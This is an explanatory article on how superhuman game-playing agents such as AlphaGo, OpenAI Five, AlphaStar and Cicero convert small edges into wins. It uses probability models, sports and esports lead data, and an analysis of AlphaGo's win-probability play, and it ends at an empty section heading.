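# How superhuman game-playing agents convert small edges into decisive wins

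## What converting an edge means, and how strong the four systems were

Between 2016 and 2022, four artificial intelligence systems reached or passed the level of strong human players in games that had long been difficult for computer programs. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, built AlphaGo for the board game Go and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2, and Meta built Cicero for the board game Diplomacy. These systems are agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. Such agents can win from advantages that look slight to a human observer. How they do so depends partly on their skill and partly on the game's rules, which can make an advantage grow or shrink.

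AlphaGo's first game against Ke Jie shows that a player can be much stronger than its opponent and still win by a small margin. Ke, then nineteen and the top-ranked player in the world, lost by half a point after 289 moves in Wuzhen, China, on 23 May 2017. VentureBeat described this as the slimmest margin possible, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, called the game "so close" in the company's press release that day, *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017). But other evidence points to a wide gap in skill. AlphaGo had beaten Ke three times online a few months earlier, during a run of sixty straight wins, and Ke resigned both of the remaining games in Wuzhen. Even the half-point game may have been less close than the score suggests, since SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo AI narrowly beats the world’s top human Go player* (2017) reported that AlphaGo held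 a significant lead through most of it. The margin can be small despite the gap in skill because AlphaGo, as Hassabis explained after the game, chose moves for the chance of winning and not for the size of the win.

An edge is a small advantage in skill, resources or position that makes one side somewhat more likely to win. A lead is the amount by which one side is ahead at a given moment, in points, gold, units or territory. The margin is the winner's lead at the end of the game. Win probability is the estimated chance that a side wins from the current position. Conversion means turning an edge or a lead into a win.

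A side can have an edge without any lead. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that predicted the winner of a Dota 2 game from OpenAI Five's internal state. Before either team had picked its characters, the network gave the team called Radiant a 54% chance of winning if it picked first. In the first game against OG, the world champions, the estimate for OpenAI Five rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first pick, before play had begun.

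Those percentages depend on how the network learned. Its training data came in segments of about thirty seconds, and only the last segment of a game contained a result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Each earlier segment used the network's own prediction at the end of that segment in place of a result, which gradually passed information about who won back to earlier parts of the game. OpenAI Five played all of these games against versions of itself, so the 65.1% is best read as the chance of winning if the other team also plays like OpenAI Five from then on. Against a weaker team, the chance of winning from the same position would be higher.

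An edge or a lead can become a win through repetition, positive feedback or protection. Repetition helps a player who is slightly better at each decision when there are many decisions to make, and a team that is slightly better in each game when the match is long. Berner and colleagues put a Dota 2 game at about 20,000 decisions for their agent, compared with roughly 150 moves for a game of Go. Positive feedback, or snowballing, occurs when being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, as when money buys equipment that earns more money. Negative feedback is the opposite effect, in which being ahead brings resistance that shrinks the lead. A side protects a lead when it is already far enough ahead to win and gives up further gains to reduce risk. If SiliconANGLE's account is right, the half-point game was an example of protection. Most games combine these routes, and the mix depends heavily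 on the rules.

### The rules of the four games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They surround territory and capture stones by enclosing them, and the player with the higher count at the end wins. A win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation called komi. In Wuzhen, komi was 7.5 points, with the half point ruling out a tie. AlphaGo had White, so Ke finished seven points ahead on the board but lost by half a point. Many games between strong players have no final margin because the player who is behind resigns, as happened in all five games of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol.

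In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Streams of weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, walk towards the enemy base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and they become stronger as gold buys items and experience improves their abilities. Berner and colleagues note that a hero who struggles to kill one creep early in a game can often kill many with a single stroke by the end. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The game lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the main building in the other's base, known as the ancient. Gold does not count towards the result, so a team can be richer for half an hour and still lose.

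StarCraft II is also a real-time game, usually for two players, each of whom runs an economy and an army at once. Workers gather the resources needed to make buildings, soldiers and more workers. Each player must repeatedly choose between making a worker, which takes time to gather back the resources spent on it, and making a soldier, which can fight immediately. Players call managing the economy and production "macro" and controlling units from moment to moment "micro". A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, though the loser usually concedes first. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes games of about ten minutes with thousands of actions and up to hundreds of units to control. Each side sees only what its own units see. No strategy is best against all others, because strategy A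 may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A.

Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and the number a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they may keep. Whoever holds 18 centres at the end of a game year wins. Chance plays no part and all units have equal strength, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only if more units support it than support the defence. Before each turn the players negotiate, often in private, but their promises are not binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

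In Diplomacy, capturing a centre lets a player build another unit, which helps to capture the next centre. But after the first few moves the neutral centres are usually gone, so every gain comes from a rival, and the six rivals can combine against whoever is in front. The seven powers start out fairly even, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a player therefore has to form alliances to gain an advantage. About half of all games end in an agreed draw.

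### Self-play and reward shaping

Self-play is training in which an agent learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. The training program makes the choices that led to wins more likely, and the improved agent then plays an opponent that has also improved. Because the two sides stay close in strength, small edges decide many of the games, and the agent gets constant practice at finding them. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, wrote that AlphaGo had become "its own teacher" after the match with Lee and had played millions of games against itself. OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. Vinyals and colleagues describe a known fault of plain self-play, in which the agent can cycle through strategies, learning B to beat A, then C to beat B, then A again to beat C, without getting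 better overall. They started AlphaStar from records of human games and then trained it in a league, a large pool of current and past agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

A different difficulty is that a game of Dota 2 gives one result after some 20,000 decisions, and that result alone carries little information about which decisions mattered. Reward shaping addresses this by also giving the agent credit for intermediate gains. In OpenAI Five's scheme, each hero received 5 units of reward for a win and 0.006 for each piece of gold it collected, so early in a game, collecting about 830 gold brought as much reward as winning. Berner and colleagues then subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes, so that heroes were rewarded roughly for a lead in gold. They also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play,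 since heroes collect far more of everything late in the game.

Shaping may teach an agent to pile up gold when it should be finishing the game. Berner and colleagues based their scheme loosely on a kind of shaping that has mathematical guarantees, but they acknowledge that the guarantees do not apply to their version. In a smaller experiment, they trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where a simple hand-written program scores about 100 and a player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins roughly four games in five. However, the agent needed much more training data than one with shaped rewards and appeared to play the early part of the game less well.

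### How strong each system was

If "superhuman" means better than the best human players at the game they normally play, the word fits AlphaGo well and the other three systems less well, though writers often apply it to all four.

| System | Game | Main result against people | Restrictions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 (2016) and Ke Jie 3–0 (2017) | Full game |
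| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 (2019) | 17 of 117 heroes; some items removed; scripted item purchases |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Full game; capped rate of actions; anonymous online opponents |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | Top 10% of participants who played more than one game | 40 games in an anonymous online league |

AlphaGo played ordinary Go against two of the strongest professionals of the day and lost one game out of eight.

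OpenAI Five's two wins over OG are thin evidence alone, since a team of equal strength would win 2–0 one time in four. Its longer record is more persuasive. In the list of matches against high-profile teams given by Berner and colleagues, it won all twelve games from October 2018 through the OG match. They also opened it to the public for four days in April 2019 to test its reliability, meaning how rarely it loses across many games, opponents and unfamiliar situations. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Excluding all the abandoned games, it still won about 99.0%.

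All of these results come from a reduced version of Dota 2. In the OG match, both teams chose from the same 17 heroes, so the champions could not use their knowledge of the other hundred. OpenAI had also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written rules, not the trained network, determined what each hero bought. Berner and colleagues think the agent would eventually have played better without the scripted parts. They did not test it with the full set of heroes.

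AlphaStar played something much closer to the full game, with all three of StarCraft II's races (factions with different units). Vinyals and colleagues entered it under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matched it with opponents and rated it by its results. The final version earned 6,275 points with the race called Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Each rating was high enough for Grandmaster, the top league. This placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players, but not necessarily above the best professionals, who play in the same league. The final version played only 30 rated games with each race, against people who did not know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against opponents who could play it repeatedly and look for an exploit, a way to beat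 a strong agent by targeting a specific weakness.

The claim for Cicero was more modest. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, the paper that introduced it, presents it as the first system to reach human-level performance in the game. Cicero played 82 human opponents over 40 league games, by Meta's count, and its average score was more than double theirs. The top-10% ranking leaves out everyone who played only once, and it depends on who entered the league. The ranking may understate Cicero's strength. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games between Cicero and human players, some of them among the best in the game, and Cicero won nearly all of them. They credit its strategy for those wins, and found it less persuasive and less deceptive than its human opponents.

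## How repetition and feedback turn small leads into wins

A player who is only slightly better than an opponent will almost always win if the contest is long enough. Gambler's ruin, a problem in probability that goes back to a letter Blaise Pascal wrote to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, shows how long it has to be. Two players start with n coins each. In every exchange the loser hands one coin to the winner, and they play until one of them has all the coins. Suppose the better player wins each exchange with probability p = 0.52 and loses it with probability q = 0.48. If each side starts with 10 coins, the better player takes everything 69% of the time. If each side starts with 50, the figure is 98%. Both numbers come from this formula:

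win probability = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^n)

In any run of exchanges that ends with the better player taking everything, that player has n more wins than losses. Swapping every win and loss gives a run that ends with the opponent taking everything. Because the original run has n more wins for the better player, it is (p/q)^n times as likely as the swapped one. Every winning run pairs with exactly one losing run in this way, so the better player's odds of winning the whole contest are (p/q)^n to 1. Here p/q is about 1.083, so each extra coin in the starting stakes raises the odds by about 8%. The odds are 2.2 to 1 if the players start with 10 coins each, and 55 to 1 if they start with 50.

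Larger stakes help the better player by making the contest longer. With 10 coins each, it lasts about 95 exchanges on average, and with 50 each, about 1,200. In a long contest, even a starting lead may not make the weaker player the favorite. A player who starts with 12 of 20 coins has a 60% chance of taking the rest if the players are equally good, but only a 41% chance if that player wins 48% of exchanges.

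In gambler's ruin, a player with 19 coins is no more likely to win the next exchange than a player with one. In many games, though, what a side has already won helps it win more. Many games also end before repetition has made the result nearly certain.

### A model with a time limit and feedback

An illustrative model can include both of these features. The numbers below show how the mechanism works and do not describe any particular game.

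Let x be the amount by which one side is ahead. Each minute, a difference in skill adds m to the lead on average, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount with standard deviation s. After T minutes, skill has added mT. The combined luck has a standard deviation of only s√T, because good and bad minutes partly cancel out. A side that starts with a lead of x0 therefore wins with probability

Φ((x0 + mT) / (s√T))

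where Φ is the normal distribution function. It converts the ratio in the brackets into a probability: a ratio of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

With s = 1 and T = 40, a side with an early lead of 3 wins 68% of games against an equally skilled opponent. A side that starts level but has a skill edge of m = 0.1 finishes 4 units ahead on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.3 units from luck, and wins 74% of games. In a game four times as long it would win 90%, because the effect of skill grows with T while the effect of luck grows only with √T.

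To represent positive feedback, the model adds k times the current lead to each minute's gain. With k = 0.1, a lead of 10 adds one unit per minute, and without any effect from skill or luck, a lead doubles about every seven minutes. Anything a side gains with t minutes left grows by a factor of e^(kt) by the end. The starting lead therefore becomes x0·e^(kT), skill contributes (m/k)(e^(kT) − 1), and the combined luck has a standard deviation of s√((e^(2kT) − 1)/(2k)). The win probability is Φ applied to the sum of the first two amounts divided by the third.

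When two sides are equally skilled, the one with an early lead of 3 units wins 91% of games with feedback and 68% without it. With feedback, the lead grows to about 164 units by the end of the game, while luck has a standard deviation of about 122 units.

It would be natural to expect feedback to help the more skilled side in the same way. But when the game starts level and m = 0.1, the better side's win probability falls from 74% to 67%. The algebra is short. With x0 = 0, the ratio contains (e^(kT) − 1)/√(e^(2kT) − 1), which equals √tanh(kT/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The whole ratio then simplifies to

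(m/s) · √((2/k)·tanh(kT/2))

Without feedback it was (m/s)·√T. Feedback replaces √T, which is 6.32 here, with an expression equal to 4.39. When k is very small, tanh(kT/2) is close to kT/2, so the expression reduces to √T, as it should.

The better side wins less often because feedback magnifies early luck. With k = 0.1, a lucky gain in the first minute counts for about fifty times as much at the end as the same gain in the last minute. Early gains from skill grow by the same factor, but luck normally evens out over a long game, and it cannot do so when a few early minutes outweigh all the others. The 40-minute game therefore tests skill only as well as a 19-minute game without feedback. Making it longer hardly helps, since the better side's win probability can never rise above about 67%.

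| Feedback | Equal skill, early lead of 3 | Better side (m = 0.1), level start | Better side (m = 0.1), 3 behind early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, k = −0.1 | 51% | 67% | 66% |
| None, k = 0 | 68% | 74% | 56% |
| Mild positive, k = 0.05 | 83% | 71% | 34% |
| Strong positive, k = 0.1 | 91% | 67% | 18% |

The last column shows how often the better side wins after bad luck at the start puts it 3 behind. It still wins more than half of these games without feedback, but fewer than one in five with strong positive feedback.

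Negative feedback also makes the better side less reliable. In this model, that side wins most often when every minute counts equally, and from a level start the formula gives the same answer for k = −0.1 as for k = 0.1. When leads shrink over time, the early minutes have almost no effect on the result, so a few lucky minutes at the end can decide the game.

Feedback also widens the winning margin. Between equal sides, the final lead has a standard deviation of about 6 units without feedback and 122 with k = 0.1. A large winning margin in a game with strong feedback is therefore poor evidence that the winner was much better.

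These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the most important one for game-playing agents is that the skill edge stays constant. If the better side instead gains its expected 4 units in the first ten minutes and has no skill edge after that, it still wins 74% of games without feedback. With k = 0.1 it wins 87%, because feedback favors a side whose advantage comes early.

The model also uses the same k for both sides, which makes them equally able to turn a lead into further gains. A side that did this better than its opponent could benefit from feedback even if it were no better at getting ahead. Finally, the model fixes the length of the game. In Dota 2, a side with a temporary lead can destroy the enemy's ancient and end the match before its opponent recovers. The average match is close to the 40 minutes used here, but the length varies a good deal. *Real-time eSports Match Result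 Prediction* (2017) reports a mean of 37.75 minutes and a standard deviation of 10.42 across 78,362 matches between highly skilled players.

### How safe leads are in team sports

Professional basketball comes close to the model without feedback. In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) examined 40,747 games from four North American competitions. They treated the difference in score as a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step. They counted a lead change each time the score was tied again after the opening 0–0.

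| Competition | Scoring events per game | Lead changes per game | Games with no lead change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 93.6 | 9.4 | 6% |
| College American football | 8.5 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Professional American football (NFL) | 7.8 | 1.4 | 35% |
| Professional ice hockey (NHL) | 5.4 | 1.0 | 36% |

The lead changes most often in basketball because teams score so often. The many baskets also give the stronger team more chances to use its advantage, just as a long game of gambler's ruin favors the player with the better odds. Clauset and colleagues estimated that differences in strength and random variation have comparable influence on the score in a typical NBA game.

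They called a lead "safe" if the other team never draws level again. In basketball, a lead is 90% safe when it equals about 0.46 times the square root of the number of seconds left. A 10-point lead is therefore 90% safe with just under eight minutes to play, while a half-time lead needs to be 18 points. Their formula for hockey makes a one-goal lead 90% safe with about four minutes left. If the teams are equally strong, a 90% safe lead wins about 95% of the time, because a team that loses its lead still has an even chance from the tie.

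The predictions fitted the basketball and hockey data well. For basketball, they overestimated a lead's safety by at most 6.2 percentage points. In American football, small leads were safer than predicted, especially in college games. Clauset and colleagues suggest that mismatched teams may explain this, since a small lead is fairly safe when a much stronger team holds it.

A random walk also predicts that the last lead change will usually come near the start or end of a game. Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From streaks to synergies*, found the same pattern in NBA games from the 2019/20 to 2024/25 seasons. They counted an average of 6.68 lead changes per game, with a standard deviation of 5.72. That is lower than the earlier figure of 9.4, but the two studies may have counted lead changes differently, so the difference is weak evidence that leads have become safer.

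Basketball has slight negative feedback. Clauset and colleagues report that the losing team scores at a slightly higher rate than the winning team, and that the difference grows in proportion to the lead. In the model, this would be a small negative k. Separately, because the other team gets the ball after a basket, the team that just scored gets the next basket only about 36% of the time. This makes long scoring runs rarer and reduces the effect of luck on the final score.

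The same lead can give one team a better chance of winning than it gives another. Bozhidarova and colleagues estimated the final-quarter lead each team needed in the 2025 season for a 95% chance of winning. Oklahoma City needed an unusually small lead and Miami an unusually large one. Oklahoma City may have been better at protecting leads, or it may have been a stronger team that would have outscored its opponents whatever the score.

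That ambiguity affects most evidence about momentum. Bozhidarova and colleagues found that NBA teams won 54.5% of games that followed a win, and took this as a sign that winning reinforces itself. But strong teams win more often anyway, which would push the figure above 50% even if one win had no effect on the next. Their comparison with shuffled results is more informative because it keeps each team's record the same. Runs of six wins were about 15% more common than in the shuffled seasons, while long losing runs were not clearly more common. If winning feeds back into later games, the effect is small.

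### Leads in Dota 2 and League of Legends

In Dota 2 and League of Legends, a team can use what it has won to win more. *Win probability estimation for strategic decision-making in esports* (Jalovaara, 2024) describes how a lead grows in League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. As in Dota 2, killing an enemy character brings gold and experience, which make the next fight easier to win. The dead character is also out of play for 10 to 60 seconds, with longer absences later in the game. During that time, the other team can earn more gold by destroying the towers that guard the enemy base.

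Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch*, used 7,046 professional League of Legends games and 7,230 professional Dota 2 games to relate a team's wealth to its chance of winning a fight. On their fitted curves, a team 10% richer than its opponent wins about 72% of fights in League of Legends and about 64% in Dota 2. The winner of a fight also collects more wealth than the loser, so a small lead can grow. But they could not measure each team's skill and fitted the curves as if all teams were equally good. Better teams are likely to be richer and also to fight better, so the curves probably overstate how much the wealth itself helps.

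In *Allocation Before the Clock*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of win probability to 2,678 professional League of Legends games and measured how that probability changed over the three minutes after particular events. From an even position, winning a fight added 8.7 percentage points to a team's chance of winning. Killing the first dragon, a monster that gives the team a small lasting bonus, added 6.0. Killing the first Baron Nashor, a much stronger monster that appears after 25 minutes, added 32.6, taking a team from 50% to about 83%.

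Most of the Baron's value depends on what the team does afterwards. When Gao and colleagues looked only 15 seconds after the kill, their model gave the Baron a negative value, because the team had not yet had time to use the bonus to take towers and gold. The bonus lasts about three minutes, and a team that uses that time badly may gain much less than 32.6 points from it.

Feedback can also operate inside a single fight, which usually becomes one-sided once one team has lost a couple of players. If five players were fighting three and each player were equally likely to make the next kill, the larger team would suffer the next death 37.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that it did so only 3.7% of the time.

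Records of who was ahead at a given minute are weaker evidence of snowballing than they seem, because a game without feedback can produce very similar win rates. Dot Esports counted 123 professional League of Legends games and found that the team with more gold after 15 minutes won 90 of them, or 73%. *League of Legends Gold Difference Analysis* puts the win rate of teams that are behind after 25 minutes at about 20%. In a 35-minute game between equal teams where the lead follows a random walk with no feedback, these rates would be 73% and 18%. With k = 0.1, the team ahead after 15 minutes would win 93% of the time, so feedback of that strength does not fit these results.

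The comparison does not show that League of Legends lacks positive feedback. Random variation in the model stays the same size throughout, while the stakes in the real game rise. Huang and colleagues found that as a match goes on, fights become more frequent and each one becomes more likely to end the match, partly because dead characters take longer to return. One late fight can therefore undo a lead that a team spent half an hour building. Larger leads are safer, but *Comeback Analysis in Professional League of Legends* finds that teams 1,500 to 3,000 gold behind after 15 minutes still win about 30–40% of their games.

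The evidence on early leads in Dota 2 is mixed. *Machine learning models for DOTA 2 outcomes prediction* (2021) reports that an earlier method, tested on data from a major 2017 tournament, predicted the winner correctly up to 85% of the time after five minutes. That accuracy may not come from the early lead alone, because a program can also learn from which heroes the teams chose or how strong the players are. *Automatic Player Identification in Dota 2* (2020), reviewing work by Yang and colleagues, reports that data from late in a match predict the winner much better than early data, because the early parts of different matches often look alike.

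### Catch-up rules

Designers often add negative feedback to stop an early lead from deciding the game, usually to keep it interesting. Dotabuff's *Never Give Up, Never Surrender* (2014) described Dota 2 games that one team had lost early, after which the rest "felt like a slow, excruciating end". Diplomacy needs no special rule to restrain a leader because rivals can combine against whoever is in front. A game between two teams has no third side to do this, so the rules have to help the team that is behind.

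In September 2014, Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, increased the gold a losing team received for killing enemy heroes. According to Valve's *Product Update* (2014), the game set the bonus by dividing the enemy team's net worth, the total value of its gold and items, by that of the team making the kill, and then subtracting one. If the enemy had 60,000 and the killers' team had 50,000, the result was 0.2. A higher result meant a larger bonus. The result could not fall below zero, so the leading team received no bonus, and it could not rise above one, the value it reached when the enemy was twice as rich.

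Valve soon decided the bonus was too large. PC Invasion's *Dota 2 patches continue to lower the "comeback" gold* reports that players disagreed about the change and that Valve cut the amounts heavily in two updates on consecutive days. Valve also reduced an older reward that tended to help the losing team, the extra gold for killing a hero who had made many kills without dying. Its maximum fell from 1,000 gold before the September change to 800, and then to 480.

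In the model, a moderate catch-up rule can make a game both less predictable from its opening minutes and a better test of skill, but a rule that is too strong loses the second benefit. Suppose a game has strong positive feedback, with k = 0.1, and a catch-up rule halves k to 0.05. Between equal teams, the side with an early lead of 3 then wins 83% of games instead of 91%. When one team is better, it wins 71% of games from a level start instead of 67%, because early bad luck does less damage. If the rule is so strong that k becomes −0.1, an early lead is worth almost nothing and the better team again wins 67% of games.

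A catch-up rule may also change how the leading team plays. A contributor to the gaming site TeamLiquid argued that comeback gold discouraged teams from attacking the enemy base. If each side lost five heroes, the defenders earned far more gold than the attackers. The leading team therefore preferred to keep collecting gold elsewhere on the map, which made the game longer. The argument is plausible, but the writer offered no match data.

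Under the original rule, one very rich hero raised the bonus for killing anyone on that hero's team, even a much poorer teammate. Valve's *Product Update* for a later version instead based the bonus on the net worth of the hero who died, at 2.6% of that amount plus 70 gold, divided among the killers. Only the losing team could receive this bonus, which would give a single killer 590 extra gold for killing a hero worth 20,000.

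Valve removed the special bonus for the losing team in version 7.25. PC Invasion noted that killing a rich hero still brought more gold than killing a poor one. That helps a trailing team somewhat, since its enemies are usually richer, but the leading team can earn the same reward. Valve continued to support comebacks, and version 7.32 increased the experience a team gains from killing an enemy hero on a kill streak, according to GosuGamers.

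A game can also offer a large prize that either team may win. Huang and colleagues treated two monsters, the Baron in League of Legends and Roshan in Dota 2, as such prizes. They calculated the prize size that would surprise spectators most, measuring surprise by how much the estimated chance of winning moves during a game. For equally skilled teams, the best size was about 2,800 gold in League of Legends and 5,200 in Dota 2, and it rose as the gap in skill widened. In a simpler game where earlier success did not affect later exchanges, the best prize for equal teams was zero. They attributed the difference to snowballing, which can make a match between equals one-sided after a lucky start.

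But a prize that both teams can win helps the trailing team only if that team has a reasonable chance of winning it. In the calculation by Huang and colleagues, the prize goes to whoever wins a fight, and the richer team wins most fights. In real matches, the Baron can rescue a losing team, but the leading team is often better placed to take it, and the trailing team may not even contest it. Gao and colleagues studied all 164 games at two major international League of Legends tournaments in 2025. Forty-five seconds after the first Baron appeared, trailing teams were 34.8 percentage points more likely than leading teams to have nobody near it. A less detailed check, which used exact player positions recorded once a minute, gave a gap of 19.7 points.

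## AlphaGo and playing for the probability of winning

In Go, a lead in points gives a player no extra resources, and the side that is behind gets no bonus. Well-placed stones can help in a nearby fight, but a ten-point lead cannot. AlphaGo therefore won mainly by making slightly better moves over a long game and protecting the resulting lead. Because it chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, its play looked careless when it was ahead and, in its one loss to Lee Sedol, reckless when it was behind.

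### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so no computer can examine every continuation of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo narrowed the problem with two kinds of neural network and a search. The paper describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind improved the networks before the matches against Lee and Ke Jie.

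The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from the games of strong human players, until it correctly predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. To train it, the team first improved a copy of the policy network through self-play, then had the value network predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game that this copy played against itself. Training on complete human games had failed earlier because consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorize the games.

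AlphaGo then used a method called Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead. The search runs a large number of simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. For every move, it records how many times it has tried the move (N) and the average result that followed (Q). At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

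and P is the probability from the policy network. A move that the policy network favors gets early attention, but its bonus u shrinks each time the search tries it. The average result then matters more.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, AlphaGo estimates who will win in two ways. One estimate comes from the value network. The other comes from a rollout, in which a much simpler program plays both sides to the end of the game, taking about two millionths of a second per move. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. The version that combined both methods won at least 95% of its games against the other variants, including one that used only the value network and one that used only rollouts.

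Finally, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. This is usually the move with the highest average, but a rarely tried move can have a high average because of a few lucky results.

Small improvements in the networks had large effects on results. When Silver and colleagues let policy networks play without search, one that predicted 55.9% of human moves won 67% of its games against one that predicted 55.4%. This suggests that a small edge per move grows into a large one over a whole game. The difference of half a percentage point does not measure the edge per move, however, because predicting a human's move is not the same as finding the best one.

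### Why points stop mattering near the end

During training, AlphaGo received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for the size of either.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give a simple formula for how the chance of winning depends on the score. They used it to build SAI, a Go program that can also play for points. If L is a player's expected lead in points after komi, the formula is

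win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−βL))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the lead is zero. The steepness β measures how certain the final score is. β is low early in the game, when a small lead can easily disappear, and high near the end.

| Steepness β | Lead of 0.5 points | Lead of 1.5 points | Lead of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 53.7% | 56.2% |
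| 1 | 62.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 99.94% | 99.9996% |
| 15 | 99.94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With a steepness of 0.1, each of these points is worth about 2.5 percentage points of win probability, so a program that plays to win has nearly as much reason to take a point as one that plays for the score. With a steepness of 5, falling from 2.5 points ahead to 1.5 lowers the win probability by only about 0.05 percentage points. Morandin and colleagues found steepness values above 5 for final and nearly final positions on a 7 by 7 board. They did not measure AlphaGo, so the table illustrates the effect but does not show what AlphaGo calculated.

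A search can easily miss a difference of 0.05 percentage points. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, Spight compared two analyses of the same game by a later program, Leela Elf, one using about twice as much search as the other. Their estimates differed by three percentage points or more in 11 of 137 positions. Errors are probably smaller when a game is nearly over, but they would have to be tiny for the search to detect one lost point.

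The formula for choosing moves suggests that if several moves have the same average result, only the bonus u separates them, and the search ends up trying each move roughly in proportion to its probability P. AlphaGo would then play whichever move the policy network prefers. That may well be a good move, but if it gives away a point, the search would no longer correct it.

With a steepness of 5, however, a program should stop giving points away once its lead falls to 1.5, because losing another point would lower its chance of winning by 7.5 percentage points. AlphaGo's leads often shrank to half a point. That would make sense if the steepness were higher in the last moves of the game, perhaps around 15, where even a half-point lead gives a 99.94% chance of winning. A higher steepness is plausible at that stage because so few moves remain that the final score is in little doubt.

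### Reducing risk or not caring about points

Go players call a move slack if it gives up points that the player could have kept. One explanation for AlphaGo's slack moves is that it chose them to reduce risk. VentureBeat reported that after the half-point game, Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". New Atlas attributed a similar account to AlphaGo's creators, who said that it sometimes gave up points when this would help it later. Another explanation, given by Morandin and colleagues, is that AlphaGo's reward depended only on winning or losing. If several moves all seem certain to win, such a reward does not favor the one that keeps the most points.

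A program that maximizes its chance of winning will reduce risk when it can. Suppose it leads by 10 points in the middle of a game and the steepness is 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning. A safe move would give up 2 points but settle a dangerous fight, raising the steepness to 0.4. The lead would fall to 8 points, but the chance of winning would rise to 96%. A program that played only for points would reject this move.

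The risk explanation works only if giving up points makes the win safer. In his commentaries on AlphaGo's games against itself, Michael Redmond, an American professional player, often finds slack moves that seem to add no safety. The winning side may lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left and then give away all but the last half-point. These moves neither remove any of the opponent's remaining chances nor lose the game. Redmond's explanation is that AlphaGo's objective is to win, regardless of the margin.

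Indifference therefore explains these late slack moves better than risk reduction does, although both follow from the same objective. Risk reduction is more convincing earlier in the game, when the result is still in doubt.

AlphaGo's fifth game against Lee illustrates each kind of doubt about what a strange move means. Fan Hui's commentary in *Challenge Match* includes AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee kill a group of its stones, although a stronger continuation was available, and its estimate barely changed. Indifference to points cannot explain this, because the estimate was 56% at move 26 and only a little above 70% by move 68, so losing points should still have mattered. The dead stones were partly useful, since they allowed a profitable attack at the bottom of the board. But AlphaGo had probably also missed the stronger continuation.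 If its search had found it, the estimate should have been higher before the exchange and fallen afterwards.

AlphaGo's solid jump at move 100 looks more like risk reduction. Its estimated chance of winning had reached 84% ten moves earlier, and Fan took the jump as a sign that AlphaGo was well ahead. The estimate was 86% after move 106 and 92% at move 144. Fan noted that the gap in points was still small then, but he trusted AlphaGo's calculation of the endgame. Lee looked for a way back but never found one, and he resigned at move 280.

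AlphaGo could not raise its estimated chance of winning much by playing the moves it had planned, because the estimate already accounted for them. The estimate rose mainly when Lee played worse than the search predicted. At move 79, for example, he made his group safer instead of pushing out into the center, which was AlphaGo's preferred move and would have left the game uncertain. AlphaGo's estimate reached 76% after its reply. Many smaller concessions can have the same effect.

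In the published version of AlphaGo, the value network predicted games between two copies of a policy network that played without search, and the rollouts used an even weaker player. AlphaGo's percentages, like OpenAI Five's estimates, therefore do not forecast results against a human opponent. Weak players often lose a lead, which pulls the average towards 50%, so AlphaGo may have been almost certain to win a game it estimated at 92%.

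### The half-point game against Ke Jie

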